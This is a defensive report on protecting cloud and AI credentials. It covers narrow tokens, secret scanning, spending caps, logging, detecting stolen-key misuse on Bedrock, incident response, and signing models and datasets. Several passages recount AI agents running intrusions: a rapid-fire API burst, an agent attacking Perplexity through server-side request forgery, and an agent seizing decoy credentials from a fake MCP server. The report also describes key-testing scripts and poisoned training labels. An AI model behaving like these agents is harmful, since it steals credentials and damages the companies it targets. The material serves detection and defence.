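A long-lived key should at least be kept in a *secret manager*, a protected store that gives each key only to approved programs. The owner can then replace a key in one place, and developers have no reason to paste it into code. Google recommends a secret manager for programs in production and environment variables for simpler set-ups. Both methods keep keys out of public repositories, but an intruder who is already running code as the approved program can still get the key.

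### Keys that permit little

The benefit of a narrow scope depends on how broad leaked credentials usually are. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,748 working credentials for 14 services from a search of the landing pages of about ten million websites. The 119 GitHub tokens among them gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories. Truffle Security found that 16.6% of the 64,024 leaked AWS keys it had verified since 2022 belonged to a root user, whose permissions the owner can't narrow.

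Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each program or machine, so that the owner can cancel one without breaking the others. It also recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production. But one preset for fine-grained tokens is "Full Access", so a company that bans only the older read and write tokens may still have very broad ones.

Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes a stricter setting that blocks a new fine-grained token from an organisation's repositories until an administrator approves it. Administrators' tokens skip this review, so their logins need the best protection. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how companies can also divide their repositories into groups, so that each team's members can reach only their team's repositories.

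In a training pipeline, it is most useful to separate the permissions for reading data, training and publishing. The training job needs to read the dataset and save weights, but it doesn't need to change the dataset or put a model into service. The publishing job needs the finished weights but not the dataset. If each job has its own service account with only the permissions it needs, an intruder who takes over the training job can damage the next model but can't overwrite the labels or replace the model that customers are using.

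A company can also require a second person to approve changes to production models. This helps only if no single credential can both make and approve a change, or switch off the rule, as LiteLLM's October intruder did with the owner's token. Permission to change the rule should therefore belong to an account that nobody uses for daily work. The approver also needs more to check than test results, which can look normal despite a problem such as Larkfield's false labels.

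### Keys that work only from certain places

Anthropic and Google let customers restrict a key to approved network addresses. A reseller's proxy sends requests from its own address, so this restriction would block most of the resale trade, provided the thief couldn't edit the list. It works well for a server with a fixed address but is harder to use for staff who work from home or cloud machines whose addresses change. Accidentally leaving an address off the list causes an outage. The restriction doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from the company's own machine.

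A phone app runs on its users' devices, so the developer can't list approved IP addresses. Anthropic and Google both tell developers to keep the key on their own server, which receives requests from the app and calls the model. Anthropic refuses requests sent directly from a web browser unless the developer adds a header to acknowledge the danger, and refuses them altogether for customers with zero data retention.

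The server has to control who uses it, which the servers behind most of the vulnerable iPhone apps in Gao and colleagues' study did not do. A safe server requires each user to log in, limits each user's usage, and adds the system prompt itself so that a user can't turn an insurance assistant into a general chatbot.

Anthropic also offers a method for iPhone and Mac apps that have no server. The app uses an Apple service to prove that it is a genuine, unmodified copy, and Anthropic then gives the device a one-hour token that can only be used to send messages to a model. Someone who captured a token from their own phone might still be able to use it elsewhere until it expires, but they could not extract a permanent key.

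### Finding a leaked key quickly

*Secret scanning* automatically searches code and other text for exposed credentials. It works best when a provider's keys have a distinctive format. Demir and colleagues' scanner found 1.9 million strings that might have been GitHub tokens, but only 119 worked because its search pattern also matched many ordinary identifiers. For Telegram, whose tokens have a distinctive structure, 186 of 219 worked. The scanner flagged 45,046 possible Cloudflare credentials and confirmed only 20. In April 2026, Cloudflare announced in *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* that its new tokens follow a recognisable format.

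Keys are best caught before they become public. GitHub's *push protection* checks commits as developers upload them and blocks any that contain a recognised key. It is on by default for public repositories, but GitGuardian points out that developers can override it. Companies can require developers to ask an approved reviewer before doing so, a setting GitHub calls delegated bypass.

If a key reaches a public repository, GitHub reports it to the company that issued it. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that the issuer checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, replace it or contact the owner. GitHub searches code, comments, wikis and public JavaScript packages. When a credential has two parts, as AWS keys do, GitHub reports it only if both are in the same file.

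Issuers respond differently to exposed keys. OpenAI's keys joined the programme in 2021, when GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would disable them automatically and that the whole process took "just a few seconds". Anthropic also revokes exposed keys, according to GitHub (2024). Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, joined the same year but only emailed the owner and left the key working. Unkey's *GitHub Secret Scanning* gives the usual reason for leaving a key active, which is to keep the customer's service running.

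That reason is weak for a key in a public repository. Revoking the key may cause an outage, but the owner will have to replace it anyway, and a thief may find it before they do. Volcengine's customers are better protected now than in 2024 because GitHub added the company's keys to those that push protection blocks by default (*Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring*, 2026).

Evidence from other leaks also favours automatic revocation over warnings. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of websites where they had found working credentials. Within two weeks, exposures fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, whereas only about 10% of exposed keys had previously disappeared in their first month. But the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked and exposures had risen again to 1,019, probably because some owners published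 their keys a second time. The study had no control group, but one isn't needed to show the gap between removing keys and revoking them. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* similarly found that most developers who tried to fix a leak on GitLab or Bitbucket, two other code-sharing sites, overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which disables a key.

AWS *quarantines* a leaked key, forbidding certain actions but leaving the key active. In *We leaked 75 AWS keys*, an experiment in which private repositories became public, GitHub reported the keys immediately and AWS quarantined them. Strangers still used the keys 139 times, mostly to check whether they worked, and 38 of these uses came after the repositories were private again. In an earlier test on GitLab, ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, neither GitLab nor AWS had reacted to a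 single leaked key after a week.

AWS's key quarantine policy probably stops some LLMjacking. Clark reports in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that AWS added about 29 actions to those the policy forbids, including some for Bedrock and SageMaker. But the cloud economist Corey Quinn, cited in The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, argues from the published policy that a thief could still take on other roles in the account and delete its activity logs. Owners also don't always disable quarantined keys. Truffle Security found 929 that still worked, and AWS had flagged 112 of those at least three years earlier.

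Scanning source code also misses keys that are added when a website is built. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the credentials exposed in JavaScript files were in bundles, the combined files that build tools create for a finished site. A build tool can copy a key from an environment variable into a bundle even if the source code never contained it. A company therefore needs to scan its published site as well as its repositories.

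### Alerts, rate limits and spending caps

Spending controls limit the bill when the other measures fail, but they don't protect files or data. Each control affects the owner's service differently.

| Control | Effect on a thief | Cost to legitimate service |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | None until someone responds | None |
| Rate limit | Slows spending for as long as the credential works | Rejects some requests at unusually busy times |
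| Hard spending cap | Stops all requests once the provider has counted the spending | Stops the owner's requests too |

An alert costs little, so every account should have one. Of the 2,754 accounts whose budgets Truffle Security could read with leaked keys, only 262 had an alert.

A rate limit is useful because it takes effect at once. Suppose Larkfield spends $2 on drafting replies in its busiest minute, and sets its rate limits so that no minute can cost more than $4. A thief could then spend at most $1,920 in eight hours, compared with about $1 million in the Jet Night case. The same limit would also slow Larkfield's own staff after a storm, when several times the usual number of claims arrive.

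Hard caps have become more common. PPC Land reports that Google now lets customers set a monthly cap on each Gemini project, after years without hard limits. OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to Torii, which sells software for managing subscriptions. Torii adds that each cap covers only its own provider, so a company needs a separate cap for each provider it uses.

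According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the company also caps monthly spending across each customer's whole billing account, starting at $250 and rising with payment history to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Customers with the longest payment histories are therefore the most exposed to charges from a stolen key, and have the most reason to set a lower cap themselves.

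In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asking for prepaid billing complained that Google takes about ten minutes to pause requests once a project reaches its spending cap. A cap can also stop legitimate work, because a thief can use up a small one in seconds and so shut down the owner's product. heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs* reports that Google Cloud's version first issues a warning and then pauses requests without deleting anything. Service resumes when someone lifts the cap or, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, at the start of the next budget period.

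A spending cap may also block requests by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had rejected requests for about 15 hours although the project had used less than half its cap. This is one user's account, and the cause is unclear.

Google Cloud's caps apply to one service in one project, so a company can set a low cap for experiments and a higher one for its product. A hard cap suits Larkfield, whose staff can write their own replies for a day. A hospital that depends on a model might prefer a strict rate limit and an alert that wakes someone up.

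### Larkfield before and after

Suppose Larkfield adopts these measures. The table compares what a thief could do with each credential, based on its permissions.

| Stolen credential | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer's cloud credential | Read and overwrite the letters until someone revokes it | Add new letters for a few hours, but not change the labelled dataset |
| Notebook role | Read and change letters and model files, and start jobs under broader roles | Read the letters, and start jobs only under the narrow training role |
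| Training job's role | Read and change files throughout the account | Read one dataset and write to one output location |
| Model-hub token | Copy or change every private repository its owner could, until someone revokes it | Copy or change one repository for up to an hour |
| Credential for the model that drafts replies | Run models from anywhere until someone revokes it | Run one model from Larkfield's server for ten minutes, at up to $4 a minute |

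The change matters most for the model-hub token. Previously, a tampered package could have taken it from the data scientist's notebook. Now only the publishing job can get such a token, and that job runs only after the manager has approved a version.

An intruder who gets into the publishing job can still replace the partner's model, since an hour is enough time to upload a 300-megabyte file. Larkfield can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve any change to the job's workflow and by specifying exact versions of the software the job installs.

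The notebook remains the weakest point, because a data scientist has to read the letters to study them. Larkfield could reduce the loss by giving the notebook a sample with names and medical details removed, and letting only the training job open the full dataset. The data scientist would then find some problems in the real letters later, or miss them.

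## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can do, but the owner still has to notice the theft and shut the thief out. Both depend on the account's logs, which by default leave out much of what an investigator would want to know.

### What the logs contain

CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records actions such as creating a user, changing a setting or running a Bedrock model. Each entry shows which identity made the request, when, and from which network address, but not the prompt or the model's answer. AWS keeps these entries for 90 days by default.

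CloudTrail also doesn't record who reads or writes individual stored files unless the customer turns this on and pays for it. Under the default settings, Larkfield Mutual's log would show that someone had changed who can open the storage that holds its claims letters, but not that someone had copied the letters or overwritten their labels. Google Cloud similarly always logs administrative changes, but for most services it logs access to customers' data only if the customer turns this on.

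| Record | On by default at AWS | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity | Yes, for 90 days | Who ran a model, created a key or changed a setting | Prompts, answers and access to individual files |
| File access | No | Who read, replaced or deleted each file | What changed inside the file |
| Prompts and answers | No | What people asked and what the model replied | Everything before the owner turned it on |
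| Billing | Yes | Which services cost more than usual | Which credential ran up the cost |

A record of prompts can show what a thief did with stolen access, whereas other logs show only that the theft happened. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, full logging exposed one of the role-play services that ran on stolen access in 2024. Some customers turn on the record but leave out the text, which makes it much less useful. For example, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials*, an alert for keys that appear in prompts or answers, works only if the log includes the text. A log that includes the text needs strict access controls of its own.

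The activity log can also help the owner judge how urgent a leak is. Wiz explains that when someone uses a Bedrock API key, the log entry lists the identity as a user if the key is long-term and as a role if it is short-term. A leaked short-term key is less urgent because it will soon expire anyway.

An intruder with enough permissions can turn logging off or delete the records. A company can guard against this by sending copies of the logs to a separate account that its everyday administrators can't change. Resellers try to avoid accounts that record prompts, so if an identity that has never managed logs looks up the logging settings, the company should investigate.

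### How thieves test a key for Bedrock

A thief with a list of stolen AWS keys has to test them to learn which ones can run a model, and the testing leaves traces. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, examined two scripts that do this testing. Both had been uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. Each script tries the credentials in a list and saves the ones that work.

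| What the thief wants to know | What appears in the log | Who else does this |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key is this? | An identity check (GetCallerIdentity) | Many deployment tools |
| Which models are available? | Requests for the list of models (ListFoundationModels), across several regions | A developer starting a project, usually in one region |
| Will a model answer? | Very short requests (Converse or InvokeModel), often to cheap models | A developer's first test |
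| Does the account have unspent credit? | A request for promotional credits (GetCredits) | Finance staff |

The sequence of entries in the table is much more suspicious than any one entry, which would not be alarming alone. This is particularly true when the sequence comes from an unfamiliar address and an identity that has never used Bedrock.

The script that McCloskey describes in detail sends a one-word message and limits the answer to four tokens. Such a request costs almost nothing, so it won't trigger a budget alert. The script normally tries small, cheap models, but it has a separate mode for Claude. AWS requires new customers to describe their intended use before they can run Claude, and the script checks for the error that AWS returns if they haven't. The log shows this error as a refused request to a Claude model.

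Only one of the two scripts checks for promotional credits, which AWS gives some customers to spend on its services. McCloskey thinks this helps the thief estimate what an account is worth. Credits may also delay discovery, since usage they cover doesn't at first add to what the owner owes.

Two platforms that Datadog had studied earlier followed nearly the same sequence but used a different operation to run the model. A company that watches for only one of the two operations could miss half of these tools. The study is good evidence of how thieves test keys, but it doesn't show how many working keys they found. For another platform, KMON_NOC, McCloskey could only infer what it does from the code of its web pages.

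Later signs are easier to recognise, but by then the thief has done more. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a FortiGuard Labs case in which an intruder with a leaked administrator's key created a new identity before subscribing to any models. An alert on the new identity or the subscription would have come before most of the spending, and before any jump in the bill.

Security companies have turned these patterns into ready-made alerts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* flags a long-term access key used to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. It would miss a thief who waits 20 minutes or uses a role's stolen temporary credentials. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* flags refused attempts to list models or training jobs. Least privilege also helps here, because a thief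 testing what a narrow key permits will cause refusals that the owner's program never would.

The entries may also be spread over several regions and services. In an AWS training scenario for investigators, a team receives alerts about failed attempts to change user permissions in one region, sign-ins without a second factor, and unusual Bedrock requests in another region. One thief, who got a server's credentials through a flaw in a web application, caused all three. An analyst who saw only one kind of alert might reasonably dismiss it.

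### Attacks at machine speed

AI agents now carry out some of these intrusions, and they tend to leave more traces than a careful person would. In November 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* described an intrusion run with an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. The CloudTrail records covered eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days. In one burst, the intruder made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, almost 400 a second. The lab built two detections from the case.

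One of Elastic's standard alerts flags an identity that makes more than five different kinds of information request within ten seconds. Nobody could type requests that fast, but ordinary software often sends them at that rate. Elastic rates the alert as low severity, which seems right, because a tool that inventories a company's cloud could trigger it every night. The alert also covers only requests made with AWS's command-line tool, so an intruder whose software contacts AWS another way wouldn't trigger it.

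The 16-day length of the intrusion matters more to a defender than the 141-millisecond length of the burst. No person could have interrupted the burst, but unless it came at the very end of the intrusion, an alert read the next morning could still have shortened the attacker's access considerably.

In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) also describe attacks by AI agents as noisy, and report "explosive growth" in successful ones during November. Their employer, Wiz, had linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in October. Wiz sells products that detect such attacks, but the growth it describes is in actual intrusions, not laboratory tests. The successful attacks also show that noise doesn't help a company that isn't monitoring for it.

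### The failed attack on Perplexity

*AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Perplexity's own account of an attack that the AI search engine company disclosed in December. An AI agent spent about two weeks looking for cloud credentials that would let the attacker use Amazon Bedrock, and Perplexity was monitoring it.

The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and explored slowly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and two more bursts followed the next day. Many of the requests tried to make Perplexity's servers request credentials from the cloud's metadata service and pass on the reply. This technique, *server-side request forgery*, gets around the rule that only the machine itself can query that service. Perplexity checks each address before its servers contact it, and says that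 these checks and its permission checks blocked every attempt.

The agent also guessed at the names of files that might hold passwords or settings. CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours, for more than 3,300 different names, and none opened a private file. AWS doesn't log lookups of individual files by default, so Perplexity had evidently turned that logging on. Without those logs, it would have had much less evidence that the guesses failed.

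Perplexity's AI agent platform detected the attacker's probing in the logs of the company's own application and alerted the security team. An alert for unusual Bedrock requests would not have helped, because the attacker never obtained a credential to try on Bedrock. Blocking individual visitors would have achieved little, because the attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 network addresses.

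While the attack was still under way, Perplexity found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were publicly accessible. The files showed that the agent had succeeded at two other companies. At one, it found a customer's access token that someone had deleted from the code but not from the repository's history. The token still worked and gave the agent administrator control of that customer's workspace. The agent also stole secrets from the second company. Perplexity warned both companies but didn't name them.

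Perplexity's conclusion that nothing got through rests on its own logs, which outsiders can't check. The attacker's purpose is also uncertain. They may have wanted Bedrock access to sell it or to run more attacking agents.

### Decoys, and how soon thieves use a key

A *honeytoken* is a decoy credential that grants nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. It rarely causes false alarms, the main problem with the alerts described so far, because no employee or program has a reason to use it. One can still occur, for example when a secret scanner tests the keys it finds.

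Larkfield could leave a different fake AWS key beside the real credentials on each machine. The tampered package in its data scientist's notebook would probably steal every credential it found, and Larkfield would get an alert when the thief tested the fake key. The alert would also show which machine the key was stolen from.

Decoys also let researchers measure how quickly thieves act, as in hrbrmstr's experiment with decoy AWS credentials. On 3 September 2026, the thief in that experiment took a credential with one machine and used it from another that had never visited the decoys, so blocking the first machine's address would not have stopped the second.

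AWS recently tried the same idea on an AI agent, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). The company set up a fake MCP server whose tools appeared to hand out cloud credentials. The agent picked the right tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, then carried out 94 actions over the next 12.7 minutes, including steps to keep its access and to map the account's storage and users.

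| Case | Date | Sample | When the clock starts | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr's decoy files | 29 August to 3 September 2026 | 53 decoy credentials | When the thief takes the file | Within ten seconds |
| AWS's decoy server | Reported 3 December 2026 | One session | When the agent finds the credentials | Within ten seconds |
| Malicious LiteLLM release | 21 October 2026 | Real credentials, number unknown | When the release appears | About four and a half hours |

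The first two rows come from experiments and the third from an actual theft. One operator committed all 53 thefts in the first experiment, and the second recorded only one visitor, so neither gives a typical time. Both experiments also measure time from when the thief already has the credential, so they leave out how long a key can sit in a public repository before anyone finds it.

For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers leaked real AWS keys on public sites and watched bots find them, check what each key permitted and try to run models, with little sign of human involvement. An owner who discovers a key in public code should therefore assume that someone has already copied and tested it.

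Honeytokens have limits too. A thief may recognise a decoy, for instance because it belongs to an account known for issuing them, or may use the real key first. A decoy on Larkfield's notebook also won't reveal that a key has leaked from a supplier.

### The order of response

Suppose Larkfield learns that a tampered package has run on an administrator's laptop, and that a stranger is now using the AWS access key stored there. The response should go in this order:

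1. Deactivate the key and take the laptop off the network.
2. End any sessions that the intruder has opened with the key.
3. Find and remove any users, keys, roles or programs that the intruder created or changed.
4. Review what the intruder wrote as well as what they spent.
5. Replace every other credential the laptop held, working from a clean machine.

Deactivating the stolen key comes first because the intruder can keep adding to the bill and creating other ways in while it works. AWS lets an administrator deactivate a key without deleting it, which makes the decision easier because the administrator can reactivate the key if the alarm turns out to be false.

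Deactivating a stolen access key doesn't end the temporary sessions already created with it, some of which last up to 36 hours. Ending them is a second step that is easy to forget. An administrator has to block the identity behind the sessions or attach a rule that refuses any session issued before a chosen time. With the rule, programs can still use the identity by requesting a new session.

People often cut the fourth step short because the bill is the most visible damage. An intruder who spent $300 on models might also have replaced a dataset, approved a model version or deleted a filter. Larkfield needs to search the log for every change made by any identity the intruder used. Without the record of file access, it can't rule out that the intruder replaced any file those identities could write to.

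Larkfield replaces the other credentials last because the earlier steps protect the new ones from theft. If Larkfield puts new keys on the infected laptop, the package steals those too. If the intruder still controls another administrator's account, they can read the new keys from the secret manager. A larger company can have different people work on several steps at once. Hugging Face, for example, began replacing credentials in July while it was still investigating.

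As a last step, someone should try the old key to confirm that it no longer works. LiteLLM's staff listed a leaked key for revocation in May, but an intruder used it in October.

### Access that survives the key

An intruder with a powerful key usually has several ways to keep their access after the owner revokes it.

| What the intruder has | When it stops working without further action | How the owner ends it |
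|---|---|---|
| A temporary session | When it expires | Refuse sessions issued before a chosen time |
| A new user with its own key | Never | Delete the user |
| A key added to an existing user | Never | Check every user for keys that nobody recognises |
| Altered code in a program that runs under a powerful role | Never | Restore the code and end the role's sessions |
| A role that trusts an outside account | Never | Remove the outside account from the role |

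Sysdig investigated an intrusion in November 2025 that used several of these. The intruder found credentials in storage left open to the public, then changed the code of a program on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, to gain the program's broader permissions. The intruder used 19 identities in all, ran models on Bedrock and started machines with graphics processors. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, describes what appears to be the same attack and says the intruder reached full administrator access in less than ten minutes. Revoking the credentials found in public storage after that would have left the intruder with others.

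Intruders can also hide in a less obvious place, the user that AWS creates for each long-term Bedrock key made in the console. PyPI's *bedrock keys security*, the description of a tool that looks for these users, calls them phantom users and notes that AWS never removes them automatically. An intruder with permission to manage credentials can add an ordinary access key to a phantom user, and that key keeps working after the Bedrock key expires. The access key carries the user's permissions, which at first cover mainly Bedrock.

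Elastic's *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* raises an alert when someone adds an access key or a console password to an IAM user associated with a Bedrock API key. False alarms should be uncommon, since these users normally need neither. Without the alert, an administrator might overlook an extra key because the user's name suggests it exists only for Bedrock.

Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* suggests other traces to look for after a theft, including temporary sessions with unusually broad permissions, changes to multi-factor authentication rules, and changes to the single sign-on system that staff use to access all of a company's accounts. An intruder who can change the single sign-on system doesn't need to keep any stolen key.

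Sometimes an intruder gets in without using any of the victim's own credentials. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes thefts between 14 and 26 October 2026 that began with credentials for an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company. Qubole's customers had created roles in their own accounts that trusted Qubole's account. The intruder used those roles to enter several customers' accounts, read stored data, collect secrets and test other credentials found there.

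To close this route, a customer had to remove its trust in Qubole's account, because replacing all its own keys would not have closed it. The customer then had to replace any secrets the intruder had read. A single customer would have found little to explain the activity, but Sentra, a data security company, recognised the attack because it saw similar behaviour in several customers' accounts.

### False alarms and automatic cut-off

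Most of the suspicious patterns in this section also occur in legitimate use. A developer following a Bedrock tutorial checks their identity, lists the models and sends a short test message, much as a thief would. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* flags changes to AI agents, which Elastic notes are common in normal development. Elastic's *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* flags a build system's key that is also used elsewhere, which is a good sign of theft. But it also flags companies that run GitHub Actions jobs on their own machines, until they add those machines to a list of exceptions.

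Even a few false alarms a week can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose an alert goes off whenever someone lists models and then runs one within 15 minutes. Larkfield's developers do this 20 times a month, and a thief does it once in two years. Over those two years, 480 of the 481 alerts are false. A system that disabled the key every time would interrupt the developers 480 times to stop one thief. Requiring a second sign, such as an address in a country where Larkfield has no staff, would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss a thief who works from Larkfield's own machine.

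The argument for cutting off access automatically is speed. AWS's decoy visitor finished its 94 actions in less time than many companies would take to wake an engineer. How much the delay costs depends on what the credential can do:

| Credential | Cost of waiting an hour for a person |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's key for drafting replies, limited to $4 a minute | $240 |
| Long-term Bedrock key, one region, at the $18,000 a day that PyPI's page gives as a worst case | $750 |
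| The same key in ten regions | $7,500 |
| Unlimited access at the rate of the Jet Night theft | $125,000 |

A good rate limit therefore keeps the possible bill small enough that a person can check the alarm before access is cut off. It does not slow the copying of files, so a credential that can read the claims letters needs a faster response than its possible bill would suggest.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies. A developer whose key stops working loses a few minutes, but disabling a production key can take down a product that thousands of people are using. An automatic system also lets anyone who finds the key cause that outage by deliberately triggering the alarm. Companies can shorten the outage from hours to minutes by keeping a second credential ready and practising the switch.

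A partial cut-off, such as AWS's quarantine of leaked keys, is meant to limit misuse without causing an outage. The quarantine still permits many damaging actions, as The Next Web notes, so it is a poor compromise for the most dangerous keys. Truffle Security found that 768 of the leaked keys still working in August 2026 gave full control of a company's account, and 526 of those belonged to a root user. An outage from disabling keys like these would almost certainly do less damage than an attacker using them.

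A better partial measure is to block only the kinds of requests the owner never makes. If Larkfield runs one model in one region, its system could automatically refuse requests for other models and regions while a person investigates the alarm. The program that drafts replies would keep running, and the key would lose most of its value to a reseller.

Larkfield could reasonably disable a key without asking anyone when it appears in public code or when a decoy from the same machine raises an alarm, because both are strong evidence of exposure. It could do the same for developers' keys on weaker evidence, since disabling one by mistake does little harm. For the key used to draft replies to customers, it could instead rely on the rate limit and phone the engineer on duty.

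## Checking models and data when a credential has failed

After cutting off an intruder, an owner still has to find out whether the intruder altered a model or dataset. Such a change can look routine in the logs, so the owner or user has to compare the files with something the intruder could not change.

### Hashes and pinned versions

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and a secure method such as SHA-256 makes it impractical to create another file with the same hash.

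Suppose Larkfield Mutual records the hash of the weights of its letter-sorting model when the data scientist finishes testing them. Before deployment, a program calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the file since the test.

Larkfield has to keep the recorded hash somewhere the intruder can't write, because a thief with write access to the weights could also replace a hash stored beside them. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash can't show whether the contents "were ever the right bytes". If Larkfield had recorded the hash of its claims letters after the thief relabelled them, the altered file would pass every later check.

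*Pinning* uses a hash to choose what to download. Hugging Face's software lets a user ask for a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The hash must be given in full, not as the seven-character abbreviation that developers often use. Only the commit hash is fixed, because someone with write access can delete a tag such as "v1.0" and give the same name to another version.

Downloads follow the main branch by default, so users must choose to pin a specific version. Those who never did may still have an older copy to compare, because the download software keeps the previous file when it fetches an updated one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*.

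Pinning a version protects better against a stolen write token than against a break-in at the hub itself. Unless the user's software recalculates the hashes of the files it receives, the user is trusting the hub to send the requested version.

### One signature for the whole model

*Artifact signing* attaches a cryptographic signature to a file. Unlike a hash, the signature shows who approved the file, as well as whether it has changed since. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

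The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for models in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
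2. It lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail.

A signature that covers only the weights can't reveal changes to a model's templates or metadata. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these parts of a release, which publishers often change after signing the weights. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as code they can edit freely. The malicious instructions that appeared in two Hugging Face models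 in November 2026 were in a template of this kind.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises publishers to sign a model as early as possible, because someone inside the company could alter it between training and publication. It advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

The later check takes longer for larger models. At a gigabyte a second, hashing Larkfield's 300-megabyte model takes less than a second, but hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes, a long wait for a company that starts extra servers when demand rises. Software can shorten the wait by hashing several files, or parts of a large file, at once.

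### Signing without a stored key

A publisher that signs with a long-lived private key has another credential to protect. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this by relying on the publisher's login. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to the publisher's identity and lasts about ten minutes. The publisher's software signs the file and then deletes the key. A timestamp or an entry in a public log lets users confirm later that the signature was made within those ten minutes.

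There is no key left to steal, but a thief who can log in as the publisher can still sign. Larkfield could detect this by watching the public log for signatures in its name that none of its staff or programs made, although some users might have loaded the model by then.

Chainguard, a software security company, found a flaw in Sigstore that removed the ten-minute time limit on signing certificates. With one stolen login token, an attacker could have forged valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes that day. A ten-minute certificate limits the damage from a stolen token only if the software that checks signatures enforces the time limit correctly.

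### A weights file replaced under the same name

Suppose Larkfield publishes a signed model on Hugging Face. A thief with a write token replaces the weights but keeps the file name. Three users download the model the next day.

| User | What arrives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Follows "main" | The altered weights | A normal download, with a new commit hash if the user looks |
| Pins the original commit | The original weights | Nothing unusual |
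| Follows "main" and verifies the signature | The altered weights | A failed check, because the weights don't match the manifest |

The user who pinned a commit is safe but doesn't learn that anything is wrong. If Larkfield's page now advertises an improved version, that user might move the pin to the thief's commit. The user who verifies the signature gets a warning and can tell Larkfield. Pinning the commit and verifying the signature together give the best protection.

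The thief could avoid the failed check by deleting the signature, if the user's software accepts unsigned models. The thief could also sign the altered model under another identity. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the user's software has to require that the signature be Larkfield's.

The thief could instead restore an old Larkfield model along with its original signature. The signature would match the files, because Larkfield did approve them. Users would then get a model that Larkfield may have withdrawn because of a fault. Preventing this requires a pin or a current list of approved versions.

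If the thief can sign as Larkfield, the altered model passes the check, just as LiteLLM's malicious October release had a valid signature. Larkfield should therefore use separate credentials for uploading and signing models.

### Records of how a model was made

A *provenance record* is a signed statement of how a file was produced. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, covers the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the input components. For Larkfield's model, the record would include the hash of the claims letters, the commit of the training code and the identity of the training job.

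Such records helped investigators after attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, in December 2024. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and had valid records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked API token, and those releases had no records, so investigators could tell which releases came from the token.

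Some package stores add their own signature to every upload. Nesbitt points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. The signature protects users against later changes to the file, for example on a copy of the store, but not against the thief. If the project normally publishes provenance records, a missing one is much more informative than the store's signature. A valid record doesn't prove that a release is safe, because the intruder may have taken over the workflow that produced it.

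In Larkfield's case, the thief relabelled the letters before the training job read them. The job's record would contain the correct hash of the altered file, so nothing in it would look wrong. To stop the training run, Larkfield would need the people who labelled the letters to sign their version and the job to reject any other. Even without these, once someone discovered the false labels, Larkfield could find every model trained on the altered file by searching the job records for its hash.

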